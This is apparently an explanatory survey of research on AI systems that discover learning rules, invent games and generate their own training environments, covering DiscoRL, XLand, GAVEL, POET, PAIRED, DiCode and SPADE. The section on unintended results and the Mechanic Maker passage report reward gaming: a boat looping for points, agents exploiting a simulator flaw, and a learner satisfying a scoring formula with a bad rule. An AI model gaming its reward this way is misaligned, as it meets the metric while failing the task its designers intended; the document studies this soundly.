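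The predictions with no assigned meaning turned out to be useful. They often spike shortly before a large reward, and they carry information about how undecided the agent will be in later choices, though nobody told the system to track either.

Oh and colleagues ran the search on two sets of games, both designed by people. Disco57 came from 57 Atari games. For Disco103, they added ProcGen's 16 games with randomly generated levels and DMLab-30's 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds.

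| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments used in the search | 57 | 103 |
| Agents | 128 | 206 |
| Computing | 1,024 processor cores for 64 hours | 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | beat published rules designed by people | about the same as Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game | competitive | human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest | better than Disco57 |
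| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | below Disco103 | close to MuZero |

Disco103 also did better on ProcGen and DMLab-30, but its search had used both. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban make a fairer comparison because neither search had used them, and Disco103 did better on all three. So the search over more varied games found a better learning rule than the search confined to Atari.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from variety, because the search for Disco103 also used nearly twice as much computing, about 123,000 core-hours against 66,000 for the search on Atari alone. Oh and colleagues found that performance rises with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments and with the total amount of experience, and Disco103 had more of both. A cleaner test would use the larger amount of computing on Atari alone.

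An earlier DeepMind system suggests that even a narrow set of environments can produce a learning rule that works more generally. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule found using only toy environments. Agents using that rule still learned to play Atari games reasonably well.

All 103 environments also had only one learning agent, which could have limited the result. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 with partners that were learning too. In a short navigation task, teams improved their joint score by 1.07 points. But when the trained agent was paired with the untrained version of its partner, it scored 0.12 points lower than it had before training, so the team's improvement had hidden a decline in the agent's own skill.

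After eight times as many training steps, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard learning method that people designed for teams. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, Disco103 averaged 9.96 points with unfamiliar partners, while MAPPO averaged 2.99. The missing experience evidently did some harm, but it did not make Disco103 worse than a rule designed for teams.

DiscoRL could also discover only the kinds of learning rule that its design allowed. People chose the agent's design, the use of targets for learning, the measure of distance from a target, and the method of improving the meta-network. The system cannot express a rule that works without targets, however well that rule might perform. The search also improves its current rule in small steps, so it may never reach a better rule that is very different.

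### Why 25 billion tasks ran out of surprises

Adding environments by hand is slow, so DeepMind built XLand, a system that assembles them automatically. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes each task as a combination of a game, a three-dimensional world and other players. The goals are short statements such as "be near the purple cube", which the system can join with "and", "or" and "not". In hide-and-seek, each player's goal is to see the opponent without being seen. During training, the system picks tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for the agent.

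Each agent in the final generation met 3.4 million different tasks over 200 billion training steps. The agents then earned at least one moment of reward in every new task that the system generated for evaluation, except for a handful that even a human could not do. That is a low bar, but the agents also coped with games that people had designed and kept out of training, and they sometimes built ramps from loose objects to reach a goal.

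DeepMind suggested that this kind of learning might continue indefinitely, limited only by the range of environments and the agent's neural network. Both limits appeared in the follow-up work, in which an agent called AdA trained in XLand2, which has about 25 billion possible task variants. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that the novelty of AdA's abilities, as judged by a human observer, began to level off after about a month of training.

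A month may be enough for 25 billion tasks because a large number of tasks can require only a small number of skills. A child who has learned to carry can do all 8.1 billion additions of one five-digit number to another. XLand's tasks similarly reuse the same materials in new arrangements. An agent that can find a purple cube learns little from finding a yellow one, and no arrangement of cubes and ramps will require it to read a map or bargain over a price if the system has no maps or prices. Choosing tasks of the right difficulty helps an agent learn the skills the system can teach sooner, but doesn't add to those skills.

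The agent's network also contributed to the plateau, which came before AdA had exhausted XLand2. Hughes and colleagues report that a larger network and a larger number of tasks each helped AdA handle a wider range of new environments. If AdA had already learned everything it could from the tasks, a larger network would not have helped. Hughes and colleagues still expect that AdA would run out of novelty with ten times the computing power, unless someone supplied both a richer environment and a more capable agent.

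### Video games without the familiar clues

A specification also includes how the world looks to the learner, which can change while everything else stays the same. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) designed a simple game where a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing the layout, the reward or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, with no instructions about the goal.

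| What players saw | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
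| All of these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 |

People were relying on knowledge from outside the game. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of the 120 did so when both were plain blocks. The 20-minute figure for the hardest version may be too low, because many players gave up before finishing.

A learning program starts with no information about what a key is for, so altering the graphics should hurt it less than it hurts people. The full game was too hard for the programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues had to use a smaller one. They also had to add a form of artificial curiosity, which rewards the program for reaching situations it predicts poorly. In an initial comparison, the program needed about 4 million actions with either set of graphics, while people needed about 3,000 with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the altered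 ones.

In further tests, the program did about equally well after the researchers disguised the objects, hid them among decoys or filled the empty space with texture. It needed nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the program's convolutional layers, which have a built-in assumption of visual similarity. But they averaged only runs in which the program finished the game, so the results don't show whether the disguises made it fail more often.

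Redrawing the games slowed learning but made nothing impossible to learn, because the best route was the same in every version. In the corridor example, this would be like making the door harder to find while keeping the "open" action and the points behind the door. The changes also affected people and programs differently, which suggests that the same specification can help one learner and hinder another.

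Dubey and colleagues included one game in which human knowledge was a handicap. It showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The rules allowed the players to find the hidden rewards, and only their assumptions stopped them.

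### Results that nobody intended

Learners also find strategies that the people who wrote the rules did not anticipate. One example of specification gaming, or exploiting a flaw in the reward, comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI used in 2016. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles, hitting them repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

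OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment produced more inventive behavior. Two teams of simulated agents played in an arena with boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if any of them was visible. The seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

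Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. The seekers then found a trick that the researchers had not known was possible. They used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the floor. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before the seekers could move.

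AlphaZero showed a milder form of the same thing in the chess variants. In Self-capture, it sometimes took its own queen when it was already winning. Quick and slow wins earned the same reward, so training did not discourage this.

These cases are good evidence that learners can do things that the people who wrote their rules didn't plan, but they don't show learners breaking those rules. Box surfing was possible because someone had written a simulator that allowed it, and OpenAI's programmers could have removed it by changing how agents move. The circling boat succeeded at getting a high score, though it didn't race the way people had wanted.

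### Limits and differences

The chess variants show a difference rather than a limit, because no common measure ranks one version's discoveries above another's. The redrawn video games show a difference in speed, and the hidden rewards show a limit that came from the players. DiscoRL is the best evidence that a specification can limit discovery, since Disco103 outperformed Disco57 on games that neither search had used, although the extra computing may explain part of the gap. AdA's plateau is weaker evidence, because the size of its network also contributed to it.

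This evidence does not show that *human* authorship is the problem. People designed every game that DeepMind added for Disco103, so the limit it exposed was the narrowness of Atari, and adding more human-designed games eased it. XLand2 levelled off even though it assembled its own tasks. A direct test would compare human-written and machine-written environments with equal variety and equal computing. The nearest attempt so far is small. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) searched for a learning rule using 16 randomly generated games, and the resulting rule beat Disco103 on one of six human-designed games after far less training.

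## How can an AI invent new games?

People thought up the nine chess variants, and AlphaZero only showed how each one would play. In *automatic game design*, a program proposes the rules as well. Most systems repeat a loop:

1. The program writes a game in a formal language that a computer can run.
2. Artificial players play the game many times.
3. The program turns the results into a score, which stands in for how good the game is.
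4. It keeps the best games, alters them and returns to step 2.

### One game and one mutation

The board game Yavalath is short enough to show whole. Two players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board with 61 spaces. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses. In Ludax, a language for board games that Todd, Padula and colleagues (2025), in *Ludax*, introduced, the rules look like this:

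```
(game "Yavalath"
  (players 2)
  (equipment
    (board (hexagon 9))
    (pieces ("token" both)))
  (rules
    (play (repeat (P1 P2)
      (place "token" (destination (empty)))))
    (end
      (if (line "token" 4) (mover win))
      (if (line "token" 3) (mover lose))
      (if (full_board) (draw)))))
```

The computer checks the "end" rules from top to bottom. Every row of four contains a row of three, so the winning rule has to come first. A player who builds a row from one end loses at the third piece, so the winning move has to fill a gap, as in X X _ X.

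A mutation changes a small part of the code. For example, it might raise both numbers by one:

```
(if (line "token" 5) (mover win))
(if (line "token" 4) (mover lose))
```

The result is a slower game with longer lines. A different mutation might swap the order of the two rules. The game would still run, but nobody could win with four in a row, because the computer would check for a row of three first and declare a loss. Both mutations are valid code, so a design program needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

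### From learnability to Yavalath

In 2008 the computer scientists Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber searched a space of simple grid games that included a basic version of Pac-Man. In *Automatic Game Design*, Togelius (2008) describes their two problems: how to define such a space and how to measure whether a game is fun. They could not rate a game by watching an expert program play it, because no program could play every game in the space.

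They used learnability to predict fun. According to Togelius, a beginner should be unable to win a good game at first but get better with practice and eventually win. The test therefore started with random moves, because a beginner has little to learn from a game that random play can win.

At about the same time, Cameron Browne built Ludi, which evolved board games similar to checkers, Go and Othello. Ludi's score was much more elaborate. Sorenson and Pasquier (2010) report in *The evolution of fun* that it was a weighted sum of 57 criteria Browne had collected from psychology, aesthetics and correspondence with game designers. They doubted that such a complicated formula would carry over to other kinds of game.

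Yavalath, one of Ludi's games, went on sale commercially and, according to *General Video Game Rule Generation*, ranked among the 100 best abstract games in 2011. It remains the clearest evidence that people will choose to play a game designed by a machine. But we can infer little from one success about how often a program like Ludi produces a game worth playing.

### GAVEL

Early systems changed rules more or less at random, so most changes damaged the game. *GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to suggest changes that were more likely to make sense. GAVEL works in Ludii, a successor to Ludi's language and the model for Ludax. Ludii builds rules out of *ludemes*, keywords for common parts of board games, such as "hop", "slide" and "empty". People had already translated 1,182 games into Ludii.

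To prepare the examples, the researchers replaced the names of games and pieces with neutral labels. They dropped puzzles, experimental games, games in the Mancala family and games with very long descriptions. That left 574 games for training and 14 to start the search.

CodeLlama, a language model for computer code, was trained on games with one bracketed expression removed at a time. It learned to fill each gap using the code before and after it. The 574 training games supplied 49,968 gaps.

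**Altering games.** GAVEL removes a random expression from a game and has the model write a replacement. The search starts from the 14 games the model has never seen, because it might have memorised the others and put the missing code back.

An ordinary search tends to fill up with near-copies of its best game. To keep its games varied, GAVEL uses MAP-Elites, which sorts them into a grid of 1,600 cells. Ludii describes every game by 510 features, such as whether the two sides are different or how captures work, and GAVEL compresses these into two numbers that determine the game's cell. A new game enters the grid if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there. A strange game can therefore stay in the grid even when games in other cells score better.

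GAVEL starts its scoring with cheap tests. A game gets −3 if the code doesn't compile and −2 if nobody can play it. Programs that move at random then play 100 games. The score is −1 if one side wins far more often than the other, or if players have a choice of moves in fewer than half of the positions. Games that pass go on to ten matches between programs that search ahead, from which GAVEL calculates five measures between 0 and 1:

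- balance (*b*), which is highest when both players win equally often
- decisiveness (*d*), the share of games that are not drawn
- completion (*c*), the share that reach an end
- agency (*a*), the share of turns that offer more than one legal move
- coverage (*v*), the share of the board that players use

A sixth measure, strategic depth (*s*), is the share of games that a searching program wins against a random one. The final score is the harmonic mean of all six:

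fitness = 6 / (1/b + 1/d + 1/c + 1/a + 1/v + 1/s)

A single low score lowers the harmonic mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. A game that scores 1 on five measures and 0.1 on balance would have an ordinary average of 0.85, but its fitness, which is the harmonic mean, is 0.4.

Each run produced 4,500 altered games in about two days. Todd and colleagues compared GAVEL with the same model altering only the 14 original games, and with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The figures are averages over three runs.

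| Method | Cells with a playable game | Cells with fitness above 0.5 | The same, in cells with no existing Ludii game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 118 | 107 | 22 |
| Same model without the search | 89 | 83 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 81 | 15 |

Keeping the best games and altering them again produced about 30% more good games than altering the originals each time. The lead in the last column, which matters most for invention, could be chance, since it wasn't statistically significant with only three runs.

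Experts who knew the Ludii collection then played some of the high-scoring games and singled out YavaGo, a descendant of Yavalath. It has the longer lines shown above and adds Go's capture rule, which lets a player remove enemy pieces by surrounding them. Another high-scoring game, Havabu, is a version of the connection game Havannah in which players may not place a piece next to the previous move, a restriction that came from a different game in the collection. Both games combine existing rules in ways that no game in the collection did.

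The experts also found games with rules that did nothing. For instance, GAVEL might add dice without any rule for rolling them. Its score doesn't detect this, because the rest of the game plays normally. The score could miss the swapped rules in Yavalath in the same way. Todd and colleagues accept that their measures are only minimum requirements, and they relied on people to pick the interesting games from those that scored well.

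### Random rules and written rules

A program could also skip the language model and pick rules at random. Ludax tried both methods, producing 100 games with each. The random generator chose among the continuations the grammar allowed at each point. The language models received the full grammar, the code of some existing games and, to encourage variety, a nonsense title such as "Outstanding Rainbow Spaniel".

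| Source of the games | Playable | "Interesting" | Median score of playable games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing games | 100% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Random choice | 4% | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 83% | 0.59 |
| Llama 4 | 82% | 42% | 0.49 |

An earlier argument was that a useful generator of rules must be biased towards some worlds over others, and that the random generator fails because it has no such bias. The language models' bias came from human writing and from the games in the prompt. But "interesting" only means a score above 0.4 on a formula like GAVEL's, and no person played the games. Todd and colleagues also did not measure variety, so some of the 83% may closely resemble the games in the prompt.

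Ludax's other contribution is speed. It runs games on graphics processors, and in the tests most relevant to training AI it was about 3 to 450 times as fast as Ludii. This speed means a design program can play more test games and reject more bad designs.

Including human-written examples in the prompt can greatly improve the games a model writes. In *ScriptDoctor* (Earle, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote entire puzzle games, including the levels, in a language called PuzzleScript. It received any error messages and the results of a program that tried to solve each level. Without human examples, 30% of the games compiled and none had a level that the program could solve. With examples, 70% compiled and 40% had at least one solvable level. The most complex games were often complex because their rules were broken, so complexity is an unreliable sign of quality.

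### How the artificial player shapes the rules

Every score in this kind of system depends on who plays the test games. In *Mechanic Maker 2.0*, Jara Gonzalez, Cooper and Guzdial (2023) changed the player to see how the rules would change. In their video game, a character has to get past a T-shaped obstacle to reach a trophy, but its jump is too low. The design program invents one extra ability, such as "if your height is below 8, add 9 to it", which the character may use whenever the condition holds.

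In one version, a planning method called A* tested each ability by finding the shortest route to the trophy. In the other, a reinforcement learner started from scratch each time and had to work out by trial and error what the new ability was for. The researchers ran each version until it stopped producing new rules.

| Artificial player | Different rules found | Change jump force | Change speed | Change horizontal position | Change height |
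|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* planner | 12 | 26% | none | none | 74% |
| Reinforcement learner | 20 | 15% | 45% | 5% | 35% |

The planner can time a jump perfectly, so it does well with abilities that work only at an exact spot. The learner makes many random moves, so it struggles with precise timing but comes across more possibilities. In one case, it found that a large enough burst of speed carried the character through a wall.

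The learner also exploited the scoring. The researchers wanted to avoid abilities that just transport the character to the trophy, so they favoured abilities that players used about as often as their ordinary moves. The learner sometimes satisfied this formula by moving away from the trophy first and then using the new ability to jump to it. This is specification gaming within the design process, and it allows a bad rule to score well.

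The comparison is imperfect because the two versions used slightly different scoring formulas. Jara Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that rules tested by a learner may suit people better, since people also have to learn a new game. This is plausible, but they did not test it with people.

### What happens when people are the judges

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) ran one of the more careful comparisons of human and machine game designs. They asked each participant to invent a one-player game in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, then translated 98 of the games into code by hand.

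The researchers made damaged copies of the human games by replacing random parts of the code. They then trained a scoring function to tell the originals from the copies using 89 features, rather than writing a formula for fun themselves. A MAP-Elites search used this function to produce 2,000 new games. The researchers call a new game "matched" if it fell into the same cell as a human game, and "unmatched" if no human game occupied its cell.

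A hundred other people rated a sample of the games without knowing who or what had designed each one. They rated matched games about the same as human ones on all seven questions, including fun and creativity. They found the unmatched games harder to understand, less fun to play and less like something a person would invent. An unmatched game might combine throwing golf balls with arranging blocks for no apparent reason.

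The matched games played substantially differently from the human games, so they were not copies. But the program did worse on games less like its examples, and a new kind of game would have to be unlike them. The scoring function had a similar tendency, because a function that learns what human games have in common will score typical ones highest. Games with higher scores seemed more fun and more human to the raters, but also *less* creative.

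Newer work is still testing very few people. Nasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mortar*, describe a system that evolves individual game mechanics, such as summoning allies or breaking walls, and builds complete games around them. Mortar's test is whether better players win more. Five artificial players, ranging from a strong search program to one that does nothing, try each game, and the system compares their results with the expected ranking:

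τ = (C − D) / (p(p − 1)/2)

Here *p* is the number of players, *C* is the number of pairs that finish in the expected order, and *D* is the number that finish in the wrong order. Five players make ten pairs. If only the random player and the idle player swap places, τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8.

Ten people then compared three pairs of Mortar's games. The overall rating is the total votes for interesting, novel, fun and easy to understand, minus the votes for frustrating.

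| Games compared | Votes for fun | Overall human rating | Mortar's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreasureHunt / HuntBreakout | 1 / 7 | 3 / 22 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| AllyCraft / CrystalCavernsCommander | 6 / 3 | 17 / 6 | 0.8 / 0.3 |
| MagneticProwess / HeroHunt | 4 / 5 | 10 / 16 | 0.6 / 0.3 |

The automatic score picked the people's favourite in two of the three pairs. Tossing a coin would do at least that well half the time, so the study can't show that rewarding skill is a good substitute for asking people.

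RuleSweeper, which researchers at New York University presented in September 2026, uses a language model to invent new rules for Minesweeper. Tsumiki's *「レベルではなく、ルールを生成する」* ("Generate rules, not levels", 2026) reports that 100 attempts produced 51 playable variants, including some in which the mines move. Three kinds of program tested whether the variants were playable: one that guesses, one that reasons with symbols, and a language model.

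Some researchers are trying to simulate human players more accurately. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), 238 people predicted how unfamiliar board games would turn out, and 302 others played such games. That work led to the "Intuitive Gamer", a simulated beginner that looks only a little way ahead. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process*, Collins, Todd and colleagues (2025) used it to score games from a collection of 484, each invented by a different person who had just seen 11 examples. On average, the invented games scored higher for fun than the set the examples came from. A model of invention that included this kind of imagined play fitted people's games better than one based only on resemblance to the examples. People also seem to invent games by proposing one and then playing it in their heads.

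In *MeepleLM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model to criticise a board game's rules as different kinds of player would. In their user studies, participants chose its feedback over the alternatives 70% of the time. Such a critic may save a designer time, but its criticism is still based on the opinions of the players it imitates.

### What people still supply

The rule language limits which games an AI can invent. GAVEL can combine ludemes in new ways, but it can't add one, because code with an unknown keyword doesn't compile. Ludax is narrower and covers only turn-based games for two players who can see everything. It can't express some of the 484 games that people invented, such as those played in real time, even though ordinary people came up with these in a few minutes. Mortar partly avoids this problem by writing games in Python, a general programming language, but people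 still supplied a template for games on a flat grid, a set of tiles and a list of the types of mechanic to look for.

**The example games.** GAVEL learned from 574 games, *ScriptDoctor* drew on a collection of 610, and the bedroom study had 98. The examples don't all have to be made by people. Yavalath, which Ludi made, was one of the 14 games GAVEL started its search from, so a new game has already been derived from a machine-made one. But Browne himself called Ludi's games "recombination games", and Ludi made none of the other 13 starting games. Some systems take even the new idea from people. For *AI GameStore* (2026), which builds games to test AI models, two students played 30 games and proposed a twist for each, and a language model wrote the code.

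People chose the tests of a good game, such as whether it is learnable, is balanced or rewards skill. Davidson and colleagues let a program learn the test, but it learned from human-made games. People also define what makes one game different from another. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that filling a grid such as GAVEL's shows variety only in the features that someone chose to measure. In *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026), AI agents build browser games from written briefs, and the automatic test measures how faithfully each game follows its brief. It therefore rewards carrying out a design well, not inventing one.

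A shortcut to save computing time can determine which games GAVEL keeps. GAVEL stops any test match that reaches 50 moves per player and calls it a draw. Professional games of Go often last more than 200 moves in total, so full-sized Go would probably score close to zero for decisiveness. Its overall fitness would then be so low that almost any other playable game in the same cell could replace it.

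## How can an AI build the worlds it trains in?

A world built to train an AI can be tedious to play, as long as the AI gets better at something by playing it. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) made an early case for letting machines write these worlds. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, argued that researchers keep designing parts of their systems by hand and later find that a program can learn better ones, as happened with image recognition around 2012. An *AI-generating algorithm* would take this as far as possible by learning the structure of its neural networks, its learning rule and the environments it trains in, until general intelligence emerged.

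DiscoRL has since learned much of a learning rule, though in games that people made. Clune expected the environments to be the hardest part, and few researchers had worked on them. He cites evolution as evidence that the plan can work, because it produced human minds without anyone setting the problems. That proves it is possible but doesn't show how much time and resources it would take, since evolution had a planet and billions of years.

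### A space that contains every world

Clune calls a way of describing environments *Darwin-complete* if it can express any possible learning environment. The name echoes "Turing-complete", the term for a programming language that can express any computation. Describing obstacle courses by ground roughness, gap width and stump height is far from Darwin-complete, because no setting of those numbers produces a door, a lake or a game of chess.

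Clune suggested that a neural network that generates whatever the learner sees could serve as a complete description. In an early test, such a network made training images for a second network that was learning to recognise handwritten digits. The images looked nothing like digits to a person, but the second network learned four times as fast from them as from real images of digits.

A larger space is also harder to search. Clune conceded that a network able to produce any world might be too expressive to be practical, and suggested restricting it to a physics simulator. Clune also hadn't settled how to reward an *environment generator*, a program that produces new environments for a learner. Rewarding it for producing intelligent learners would fail at the start because every candidate would score zero, as bacteria would on an IQ test.

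Clune's best guess was to reward an environment if agents trained elsewhere learn it faster than beginners do and still have something to learn there. Most later methods try to measure the second condition, which rules out worlds that are too easy or too hard.

### POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried the idea on obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. POET pairs each course with its own agent:

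1. One agent starts training on one easy course.
2. When an agent does well enough, POET copies its course and changes the copy slightly, for example by widening a gap.
3. POET tests the current agents on the new course. It discards the course if all of them find it too hard or any of them finds it too easy.
4. A copy of the agent that did best moves to the new course and trains there, while the older agents carry on with theirs.
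5. From time to time, POET tries agents on one another's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Step 5 helps agents that are stuck. On flat ground, a walker might learn to shuffle along on its knees. It would never reach an upright gait through small improvements, because any small change to the shuffle would make it fall. A walker trained among stumps has to stand up, and it could soon overtake the shuffler if moved to the flat course.

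Wang and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on hard courses that POET had generated and solved. These agents failed, and so did agents that approached the same courses through a series of gradually harder ones. In the terms of the corridor example, the solutions were allowed and rewarded but unreached, and detours through other courses made them reachable.

POET's courses still varied only in ruggedness and in the size of the gaps and obstacles. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says that the original also struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) criticises POET on more practical grounds, because it generates many courses, tests every agent on them and discards most of that work, using a score threshold that someone has to set by hand.

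### PAIRED and regret

Dennis and colleagues wanted a generator that adjusts the difficulty itself. In their method, PAIRED, a developer supplies an environment with some parts left blank, such as the positions of the start, goal and walls in a grid. Filling the blanks at random rarely produces anything like a maze. Training a generator to make the learner fail doesn't work either, because the easiest way to cause failure is to wall off the goal.

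PAIRED's generator tries to maximise *regret*, the gap between the best score possible in an environment and the score the learner gets there. Nobody knows the best possible score in a maze that the generator has just made, so PAIRED trains a second learner, the antagonist, and uses its score instead:

regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(learner, θ)

Here θ is one way of filling in the blanks, and U is the total discounted reward. Suppose the generator is choosing between two mazes:

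| Maze | Antagonist's score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal behind two corners | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A generator rewarded for the learner's failure picks the maze with the walled-off goal, because the learner scores 0 there and 0.2 in the maze with the goal behind two corners. A generator rewarded for regret, which is the antagonist's score minus the learner's, picks the second maze. An impossible maze always has zero regret because the antagonist fails there too. Once the learner also scores 0.9 in the second maze, regret there falls to 0 and the generator has to find a harder maze.

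If faster solutions score more, the generator proposes the easiest task that the learner can't yet do, rather than jumping straight to the hardest one. For example, the antagonist might score 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one. While the learner fails at both, regret is higher in the short maze.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, with the generator and the antagonist together making the best possible response to the learner, the learner's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. If success also always earns a clearly higher reward than failure, and some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, the learner will succeed in all of those environments too. But training with several competing learners may never reach an equilibrium, so the guarantee may not apply in practice.

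PAIRED did better than two other methods on mazes that people had designed and kept out of training. In one labyrinth, its learners reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for learners whose generator was rewarded when they failed and 0% for learners trained on random layouts. In another maze, PAIRED's learners succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did.

PAIRED's estimate of regret can be wrong because it relies on the antagonist. If the antagonist can't solve a maze that does have a solution, the measured regret is 0 and the generator learns to avoid a useful task. Luck can also inflate the estimate, because PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the learner's average. In a game decided by a coin toss, the best of several attempts is nearly always a win, worth 1, while the average is 0.5. The generator would therefore earn about 0.5 for a game with nothing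 to learn.

### Asking what people would find interesting

Even a perfect measure of regret wouldn't show whether a skill is important or trivial. A generator with a large enough space could keep producing small puzzles forever that are new to the learner but that nobody would care about.

OMNI (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves this judgement to a language model trained on a great deal of human writing about what is worth doing. The model selects tasks by how interesting people would find them, according to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026). OMNI's successor, OMNI-EPIC (Faldor and colleagues, 2025), also has a language model write each environment and its reward as code. The system then needs a *gate*, a check that decides which of these tasks to use for training. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes OMNI-EPIC's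 gate as a language model that judges how interesting each task is and stays fixed during training.

Code comes much closer to Darwin-completeness than a list of gap widths does. But a fixed judge may reject a valuable world that resembles nothing in its training data. Mitsides and colleagues, two of whom worked on OMNI-EPIC, also point out that it finds interesting tasks one at a time and doesn't arrange them into a course that leads to a difficult skill.

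### Practice levels for a hard game

The system DiCode builds a course of practice levels for Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through deeper and deeper floors. A language model writes the levels as Python code that runs on Craftax's own engine. The code can change the map, the player's starting items, the strength of enemies and the goal.

DiCode makes each new level by altering an existing one, favouring those with high *learnability*. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the learner succeeds. It is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and 0 if the learner always or never completes the level. The language model receives a description of the chosen level and the learner's results, describes a new level and writes its code. One early level gave the learner ready-built workstations and extra materials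 for making iron armour. After the learner did well, the model wrote a version without that help.

Craftax gives small rewards for easy actions such as eating, and a learner could collect those and ignore the level's goal. DiCode therefore adds a bonus for reaching the goal, set to at least twice the total reward the learner currently gets in the full game. The learner also spends a fifth of its training in the full game.

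After 2 billion steps, the average score in unseen Craftax worlds was 48.6 with DiCode and 41.6 with the best alternative. DiCode's learners made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%. They beat one late enemy, the gnome warrior, in 15% of games, which no other method's learners did. Mitsides and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Average score |
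|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.6 |
| Altering a randomly chosen level | 46.4 |
| A much smaller language model | 44.4 |
| Language model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.8 |
| Ordinary training, no practice levels | 41.6 |
| Language model gets no information about the learner or earlier levels | 41.1 |

Ordinary training did best among the alternatives, so earlier methods of choosing levels hadn't helped. Those methods could only choose among Craftax's random terrains. The practice levels helped when the model both could change starting conditions and rules and was given information about the learner's progress. Without that information, the levels it wrote didn't help.

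Learnability has the same weakness for games of chance as PAIRED's estimate, since the success rate p on a coin toss stays near 0.5. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also measuring whether the success rate is rising. They add that a fixed engine limits what the language model can invent. In Clune's terms, DiCode has a target task, which people designed.

### One model that writes the worlds and trains in them

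In SPADE, a single language model writes complete environments in Python and then trains in them, which removes both the fixed engine and the fixed generator. Both roles improve the same network. Python can represent any environment that a computer can run, so the format is close to Darwin-complete. It covers word games, physics puzzles and simulated office tools.

Along with each environment, the model writes a hint that explains the key idea without giving away the answer. SPADE then measures regret without an antagonist:

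regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one puzzle about tuning an audio system, the average score rose from 0.30 without a hint to 0.65 with one. The difference, 0.35, is the regret. A hint doesn't raise the score if the model already solves the task or if the task is impossible.

Regret has a weight of 0.4 in the generator's reward. The other 0.6 depends on how close the success rate is to the 40–60% range. The regret estimate was noisy for smaller models, which sometimes did worse with their own hints.

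Liu and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 30 billion parameters and averaged the results of eight tests in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning.

| Training environments | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.2 |
| 400 environments that people had engineered | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without human documents to draw on | 53.5 |
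| SPADE without memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE with neither that memory nor training for the generator | 40.5 |

This is the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of human-written and machine-written environments, and the machine-written ones did better. SPADE also beat the human-made set with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, but by less than 2 points, and at those sizes the human-made set was better for competition mathematics. The comparison wasn't quite even, because SPADE used extra computing to write environments and replay them with hints. GPT-5.5 is a stronger model, but the environments it wrote never changed, and they did no better than the human-made ones. This suggests that SPADE's advantage came from adapting to the learner.

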